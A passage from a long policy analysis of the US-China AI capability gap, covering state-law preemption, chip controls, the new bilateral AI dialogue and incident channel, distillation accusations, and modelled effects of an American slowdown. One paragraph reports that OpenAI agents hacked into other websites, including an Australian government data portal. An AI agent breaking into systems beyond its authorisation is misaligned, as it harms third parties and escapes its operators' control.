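The effect of the gap is clearest in rules that slow developers down. Altman's willingness to slow down depends on competitors joining in, and Amodei accepts a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake. Neither set such a condition when he promised to admit evaluators. According to thezvi, those evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That worry would apply to American rivals as much as Chinese ones.

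## How the two governments have used the gap

Officials in Washington have cited competition with China as a reason for fewer safety rules and for more control over who may use American chips and models. Their push for fewer rules has not risen and fallen with the measured gap. The White House continued to oppose state AI laws as Chinese models fell further behind, and President Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation while claiming that the US had a large lead. Beijing added binding rules for its own developers throughout, although few concern catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. A series of accidents explains that agreement better than near-equality in AI capabilities does.

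### The race as an argument against rules

The Trump administration's AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, describes a contest for global dominance. It says that the United States leads in AI models but does not estimate by how much. It recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and limit funding if those rules might make it less effective.

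On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December. The order states that the country is in a race with its adversaries and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

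In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

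Competition with China is not the industry's only argument for overriding state AI laws. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

David Sacks's June 2026 estimate of a six- to nine-month lead fitted the benchmark evidence, so he was not exaggerating the Chinese threat. It was also close to the figure Amodei gave in November when he asked Congress for limits. The two men disagree about what a lead of that size allows, and a more accurate benchmark would not settle that disagreement.

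Others in Washington were using a much smaller estimate of the gap. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed a new Qwen model in July. Epoch AI's scores put K3 about five months behind.

Trump rejected calls to slow down in September. Two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Axios reported Trump as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News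 and the Associated Press.

Trump sounded more flexible after meeting Xi again in November. "We're leading in AI by a lot," he told a Fox News correspondent, adding that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

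Trump's November remarks fit the idea that leaders accept rules more easily when they feel far ahead, but he had a domestic reason to soften his tone, whatever he believed about China. His party had just lost both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

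### Congress before and after the midterms

The main federal bill began as an attempt to combine national rules with limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after K3's release. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would stop states from imposing new obligations on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

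Trahan changed her position after the election. Her outline of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the outline would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto any resulting bill.

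Congress moved towards stricter rules without any sign that the American lead had become more secure. The election is a simpler explanation for the change. Even supporters of regulation still invoke the race with China. For example, a new cross-party group on AI safety in the House says it will curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

### The race as an argument for control

Competition with China has also led the US government to intervene more. *Winning the Race* itself recommended stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The June 2026 order against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 went further, leading Anthropic to switch the model off for Americans too. No state safety law is known to have affected a leading American model so drastically.

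Such a ban can preserve an advantage only until someone else offers an equivalent. K3 appeared five weeks after Fable 5's launch and was still clearly weaker, but it was available as a download that Washington could not recall. Chow's list of Washington's unresolved questions includes both control of access to American models and the spread of American AI around the world. These aims conflict, because a foreign company has less reason to build its business on a model that Washington may withdraw.

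Chip policy has been less consistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its most advanced, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips because China is developing its own, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

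The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on renting chips abroad, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Congress may go further with the AI OVERWATCH Act, a proposal for the annual defence bill that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding some chip restrictions to the bill.

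The table sets these measures beside the Chinese lag behind Epoch AI's American trend line.

| Date | Chinese lag in months | Rules for American developers | Chips and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 4.1 | Action plan discourages strict state rules | Action plan asks for better enforcement of chip controls |
| December 2025 | 6.3 | Executive order against state laws | Approved Chinese customers may buy H200 chips |
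| March 2026 | 7.3 | White House asks for one light national standard | No major change |
| June 2026 | 6.4 | House draft would override state laws for three years | Order bars non-Americans from Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | no comparable figure | Trump says he is open to "reasonable" regulation | Tighter limits on renting chips abroad |

The White House continued its campaign against state laws during the winter of 2025–26, issuing the order and then the framework, even though China's lag was growing. This suggests that a shrinking lead did not drive the campaign. The controls match the gap better, since the administration loosened them when China was falling behind and tightened them after China had gained ground. But these changes have other possible explanations. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and the November rule came during a scandal over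 suspected Chinese spying that involved him. The order on Fable 5 followed the launch of an unusually capable model.

### Whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models

The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable. Semafor noted in July that some AI experts are sceptical of that claim. Bessent later called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for AI-based attacks. He argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

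Semafor's columnist opposed a ban on Chinese models because nobody could enforce it. He also thought K3 was worse in use than its benchmark results suggested, because it was poor at finding security flaws and used far more tokens than its American rivals. He believed that today's Chinese open models can't do much damage, but that preparation for more capable ones should start now.

The British and American government tests support only part of this, since K3 trailed badly but still completed one simulated attack on an entire network. The point about enforcement is stronger. A ban could reduce Moonshot's income and influence by stopping law-abiding American companies from using or hosting K3, but it would do little about an attacker abroad who already has the weights.

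### How Beijing describes its position

Chinese leaders present their country as advancing quickly but still behind, and they use the gap mainly to argue for reducing dependence on foreign technology. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo that China's overall strength in AI had risen greatly but that it still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He urged officials to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts, according to the state news agency Xinhua. In September 2026, leaders were still calling for faster development and technological self-reliance, as well as for control of the risks, ABC News reported.

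Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also warned that month that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten the country's political system. He named Claude and GPT as examples of American models that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Through Chen and Bessent, each government has described the other country's models as a danger.

Beijing has continued to regulate AI despite this. Registration and security assessments have been in force since 2023, and since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data. Rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026, the day before K3's release. These rules had a commercial cost, as ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised humanlike agents in response, according to the South China Morning Post.

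A government that believes it is behind can therefore still impose binding rules on its companies. But these rules mostly protect users and control content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on how quickly its developers train more capable models.

### Whether catching up has changed China's view of international rules

China's public position on international rules has changed little. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, more than a year before R1, China already supported discussing an international AI body under the United Nations. In September 2026 a journalist suggested to the foreign ministry that the new dialogue with Washington reflected the narrower American focus on safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not say whether it was, but replied that the UN should remain the main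 channel (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026).

China objects to AI rules made without it. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service (2026). But China joined the Netherlands in a statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad, which cited the South China Morning Post. UN negotiations may suit China, which fears exclusion from American technology, because the United States can't decide alone who takes part.

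Chinese specialists distinguish safety standards from a slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published essays urging more caution. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, leading Chinese experts opposed slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, gave priority to development. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports.

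Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at the same event that AI had already begun to take part in improving itself. He shares one of Amodei's main worries but doesn't draw the same conclusion about speed. These men are advisers and academics, so their views don't bind the government, but they suggest where an agreement might be possible. California law already requires something similar to Gong's mandatory incident reports, but no speaker in the report supported a limit on the pace of development.

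### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. American and Chinese officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026 and agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*. During the same consultations, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led an exchange on AI that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid, in-depth and constructive.

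Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. They signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026), but both governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The first three rows below come from the two governments' announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The last row covers the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

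| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Military use, Shenzhen | humans involved in any military decision, and no autonomous major military action | AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military limits |

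The two governments' September announcements are almost identical apart from one point. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese text does not include this.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent announced the military understanding in a television interview, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. The administration has not explained how much human involvement is enough. As Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, a commander might approve a whole operation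 or have to confirm each strike. The two countries have not published any rules or a way to check compliance.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred a journalist to the responsible department. Taiwan's United Daily News later wrote that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, which officials were preparing as part of the trade talks. There appears to be no public account of that meeting. Since both announcements referred only to an "exchange", the governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

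The two governments also have not said how the incident channel will work. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that its value depends on how the two sides define an incident and on who answers at each end. Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing said on Phoenix TV that the governments still have to decide which events they must report to each other, and which questions concern safety and which concern the regulation of research. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more ambitious than a hotline, but it would not limit development.

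### Why the two governments agreed to talk

Goldstein and Salib predicted that both countries would be more interested in a truce if they were nearly equal in AI. China's lag did shrink in the months before the September summit, but American officials do not describe the two countries as equal. Bessent said the United States was "obviously" ahead, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan's explanation is closer to Anthropic's view that negotiations go best from a position of strength.

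The two governments had also talked when the gap was much wider. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the best Chinese model was nearly fourteen months behind on Epoch AI's index. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement can have depended on the two countries being nearly equal in AI. But China did need to be capable enough to matter, and Trump told reporters that no third country was close.

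The two sides chose what to discuss in response to the incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents from one country entered sensitive systems in the other, the first country's government would struggle to show that it had not ordered an attack. A direct channel addresses that problem, and Bessent likewise said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings.

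Trade bargaining better explains when the talks happened and who led them. Both governments wanted a calmer relationship in 2026, and the AI exchange fitted into negotiations already under way. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that in a November speech Bessent listed tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils among recent achievements, then turned to AI. But there is little sign that either country traded commercial concessions for AI safety. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead.

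Neither side has agreed to slow down. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The talks so far show that rivals can agree to warn each other of accidents, which would not slow either of them down.

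## What would happen if American developers slowed down

American developers could probably slow down somewhat and stay ahead, because Chinese developers advance as fast as they do partly by following them. By the best-known estimate, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose at most about three months of their six- or seven-month lead. They might lose none of it by delaying the release of finished models, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. But the evidence for these figures is limited, and they would be badly wrong if Chinese developers stole a leading model, or automated their own research while American developers held back.

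Measured lags can't show how an American slowdown would change the gap, because almost no developer was holding back when they were measured. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. They separate the abilities that Chinese developers get from their own chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more of these abilities come from the United States, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

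### How much of the lead comes from computing power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the gap. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the top American labs having roughly 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5.

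The result is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured, but this only weakly confirms the estimate. The estimate leaves out other ways of following the leader, such as buying training data cheaply a few months late, which should shorten the lag further. It also leaves out any advantage Chinese developers have in working with fewer chips.

The figure for distillation is the least certain part, because IFP had little to calibrate it against except evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such result, in which a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. That is a large gain, but the small model was learning from its own developer's larger one, so the result doesn't show how many months a frontier model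 gains from a foreign rival's answers.

Other estimates of the value of computing power differ widely. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the lead varies with the logarithm of the computing advantage, so each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by the same number of months.

| Source | American advantage in computing power | Lead in months | Months lost per halving |
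|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, via ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 | 13, before distillation | 3.3 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 | 12–24 | 3.6–7.2 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | 3–6, all causes included | 1.3–2.6 |

When Astral Codex Ten wrote in November 2025, the lag was about six months on Epoch AI's index, so its figure of one to two years describes the lead that America's chip advantage should give, not the actual gap between models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts the actual gap, and attributes its small size partly to both countries spreading their chips over many companies, so that no single American developer has the whole national advantage. The two rows therefore estimate somewhat different things, and IFP's estimate lies between them.

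Researchers also disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without it, which matches IFP's figures. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's outputs gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but says distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If he is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers less than IFP's figures suggest.

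Chinese progress has also been less regular than the estimate implies. Between 2023 and 2025, the gap on Epoch AI's index ranged from four to 14 months. At 3.3 months per halving, the American advantage in computing power would have had to vary about eightfold to explain that ten-month difference alone. Much of the variation probably came from something else, such as how quickly Chinese developers adopted reasoning models after OpenAI introduced them. Even if the estimate is right on average, it can be several months off for a particular model.

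### Models kept inside the companies

Published lags measure the time between public releases. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead exceeds the published lag by the difference. ChinaTalk estimates that difference at two months, which would turn a seven-month lag into a nine-month lead.

That number is the writer's estimate, and outsiders can't check it because the companies rarely say when they finished a model. The difference may have grown in November, when Anthropic suspended general releases of new frontier models. Chinese labs have also started to keep some of their best models to themselves, and outsiders don't know how good those are either.

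A developer with a hidden lead can use its unreleased model for research while followers learn nothing from it. But a government that sees only public scores when it considers regulation will think its companies have less room to slow down than they do.

### The scale of copying

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) summarised the first, which covered more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* breaks down the figures up to June. The September figures come from ChinaTalk, the Hindustan Times and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

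| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | three months |
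| September 2026 | five Chinese firms | over 180 million | five months |

The periods may overlap, so the rows can't be added up. Alibaba's daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the June disclosure to about 1.6 million in the September one. Either Alibaba copied more or Anthropic got better at detecting it.

SCSP, an American think-tank that favours stronger action against copying, stresses that these are a company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations in less detail. An exchange that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese developer does not prove that the developer trained a model on it. Qian said in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) that fears that every Chinese user of Claude is systematically copying it were probably overblown, since many of these users are students or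 professors who want to try the best tools.

The number of exchanges attributed to a developer is a poor guide to how much it gained from them. Anthropic attributed almost ninety times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in June. DeepSeek may have gone undetected more often, copied from another developer, or needed less help.

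Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Moonshot has denied it for Kimi K3. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, gives examples of American and European developers that use it legitimately, and Elon Musk told a court that AI companies generally do it. Anthropic objects specifically to the use of its models, against its terms, to build competing ones.

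ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons: fear of the White House, and Zhang's view that copying Claude can keep narrowing a company's gap with it but will hardly ever put the company ahead. The ban is modest evidence that the practice was real, since it would be unnecessary if nobody in the division had been tempted. It also suggests that one of China's richest developers thinks it can manage without distilling other companies' models.

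### If American labs used less computing power

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, a rule limits what the companies may put into development, for example their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation for computing power. If the lead varies with the logarithm of the American advantage, *R*, then:

lead without copying = 13 × log(R) / log(16)

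A sixteenfold chip advantage is four doublings, so each halving of it would shorten the 13-month gap by 3.25 months. This illustration uses IFP's numbers but is not an IFP forecast. It agrees with the one other point that 80,000 Hours reports from the same research, which is that distillation closes about half the gap, "like giving Chinese AI companies four times as many chips". In the formula, four times as many chips closes exactly half the gap.

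The effect of a slowdown on the actual lead depends on how much distillation reduces that lead as the American advantage shrinks. Distillation might always cut the lead from chips by 6.5 months, or it might always cut it in half, and IFP's figures are consistent with either.

| Computing power American labs keep | Advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
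|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 14.4 to 1 | 12.5 months | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |

The last column is more plausible for large cuts. A developer learns less from a model that is only slightly better than its own, so copying should become less useful as the gap between the two countries closes.

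By these numbers, most existing rules would shorten a company's lead only slightly. If a law's reports and audits used 1% of a company's computing power, the company would lose about a day and a half of its lead. At 10%, it would lose about two weeks. Astral Codex Ten reached the same conclusion with a less exact argument, saying that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

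A cut in computing power also shortens the lead only once if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power then stays the same. But if a cap stopped American computing power from growing while China's doubled every year, the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each year, before accounting for copying. The effect of waiting periods is harder to estimate, because a company that may not use its newest model for research can carry on with the previous one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead by less than the full wait each time, but the loss would recur with every new model.

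### If they delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model, perhaps so that evaluators can test it. Capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before, but everyone else would see and learn from each model later.

The table shows what would happen if American labs held every model for an extra six months, once that delay had taken full effect. It starts from a lead of 6.5 months and excludes the time labs already hold models back.

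| How Chinese progress depends on American releases | Months Chinese models lose | Lag behind released American models | Lag behind models inside American labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Copying closes half the distance to the newest release | 3 | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Chinese models always follow the newest release by 6.5 months | 6 | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

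ChinaTalk's example is close to the last row. If following American models saves China about six months, a six-month delay deprives it of about six months of new models to follow, and the gap between released models hardly changes. The middle row uses IFP's figures directly. Without copying, Chinese models would be 13 months behind the American labs' internal models and so seven months behind the newest release. Copying would recover half of those seven months.

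The internal lead does not shrink in any of the rows, but the public lag shrinks in two of them and almost disappears in the first. A policy that lengthened the true American lead could therefore make China appear to be catching up on every leaderboard.

Delays would also reduce the revenue that American labs use to buy chips. ChinaTalk expects this loss but doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese rivals. Defenders would also see new abilities later. A security researcher told Axios that he studies frontier models to learn how skills such as persuasion and finding software flaws are developing. He said that restricting access as Chinese models improve could leave people like him less able to anticipate attacks.

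### Where the calculations could fail

Chinese developers might find better methods of their own. At IFP's rate, a technique that doubled what a lab got from each chip would gain the lab 3.25 months for as long as nobody else had it. DeepSeek has made several advances in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still treats a shortage of computing power as a severe handicap, because labs need chips for experiments as well as for training. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese discoveries also spread to American labs.

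A long American slowdown could change this. If no new American models appeared for a year, more Chinese labs would have to attempt original work instead of imitation. AI Under Heaven quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as warning in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. Both tables are based on the assumption that Chinese labs would not get any better at original work.

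Theft would change these estimates faster, because a developer that stole the weights of an unreleased model would immediately have an equally capable one, regardless of the ratio of chips. Delayed releases make this worse, because an unreleased model is a more valuable target and stays one for longer. After such a theft, the third row of the release table would show near parity.

The calculations also assume a steady rate of progress, which would not hold if AI sped up AI research. If American labs agreed not to automate their research while Chinese labs automated theirs and doubled their pace, the Chinese labs would gain a month on the Americans every month, and a 6.5-month lead would be gone in 6.5 months. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have copied most and trail least in agentic coding, the ability most useful for automating research. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges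 in Anthropic's February disclosure came from a MiniMax campaign that concentrated on agentic coding. The American lead therefore leaves less room for a rule that limits automated research than for one that limits chips.

New chip supply is the slowest of these threats. David Feith, citing IFP, wrote for the Hudson Institute that Huawei would probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Even if Huawei doubled its output, it would add little to China's total, most of which comes from American chips. Beijing could add computing power faster by letting in more of Nvidia's H200s, which it has in effect kept out to protect its own chipmakers.

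### The evidence from November 2026

Chinese companies have begun to report delays and shortages. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both companies probably have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less to fall back on and must keep releasing models to raise money.

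IFP estimates that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. By the formula above, losing all the rented chips would add a little over a month to the Chinese lag, and losing both sources would add a little under three. Because the formula is logarithmic, it implies that restrictions on China would have a small effect, as it does for American restraint. The effect on a single start-up could be far larger. One that lost three-quarters of its computing power would fall back by 6.5 months, which makes the reported fears about Moonshot's release schedule believable.

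It is too early to see any of this in test results. The American rule on renting took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly be the only reason Z.ai missed a release planned for the same month. Data-centre owners may have turned Chinese customers away in advance. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare capacity, which suggests the rule is having an effect. Lau's and Wu's statements are forecasts, though executives rarely warn investors of delays without reason.

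The evidence on copying is even weaker. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling now that American models hide their reasoning, but the only measurements of the new defences come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. IFP's figures imply a lag of about 13 months if distillation stopped completely. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping large-scale distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has a commercial interest in both measures.

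If Chinese developers could no longer copy American models, American companies would have a longer lead and more time to spend on safety. But this would also weaken one of the reasons for thinking a slowdown is safe, because Chinese developers who no longer learned from American models would not slow down when American developers did. They would be further behind and more independent, as in the first row of the release table.

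CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes the opposite trend so far. After K3's release, it judged that China was keeping the gap to six to eight months only by relying more on American technology. That assessment dates from the summer, before the new limits on chips and copying.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

Qian asked in Washington how large a lead would permit a slowdown and got no clear answer. She doubts that 13 months or any other number would be enough. She infers that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", since every policy is meant to widen the gap and none specifies a target.

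She blames a set of beliefs she calls the "but China" bundle, in which people take China's strengths in other areas as signs that it will soon overtake the United States at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. It trains many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She thinks its supposed data advantage also matters little, because labs in both countries train on much the same internet text and recent gains have come increasingly from specialised material that Chinese companies often have to buy.

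People also argue that China is better at spreading AI through its economy, so the United States must keep its advantage in the models themselves. Qian thinks many such claims are based on official ambitions mistaken for achievements. She worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to slowing down. Trying to get ahead first can even be self-defeating, because one way to widen the lead is to let AI speed up AI research, which is what people who want a slowdown most want to limit.

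The record in Washington partly supports her view. The White House kept campaigning against state AI laws while China was falling further behind. According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it essential to keep a "decisive lead". He didn't say how large that lead should be. But her main evidence is a series of conversations, and politicians may have a figure in mind even if they don't state it.

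Fear of a small risk can also be reasonable. Axios observed in June that much of the debate is about the chance "of being surprised tomorrow" rather than what Chinese models can do today. R1 was such a surprise, and K3 was a lesser one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI disaster by two percentage points and raise the chance of China taking the lead by five. The slowdown would be worthwhile only to somebody who thought the disaster at least two and a half times as bad as China taking the lead. Somebody who thought the two equally bad could understand the benchmarks perfectly well and still reject the slowdown, even though the American lead would very probably survive it.

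Anyone who takes seriously a 5% chance of losing the lead should also take seriously a small chance of disaster, so caution alone doesn't favour racing. As the lead grows, a given delay is less likely to lose it, and at some point the delay becomes worth the risk. An official who is cautious in this sense should be able to say roughly how long a lead would justify the delay.
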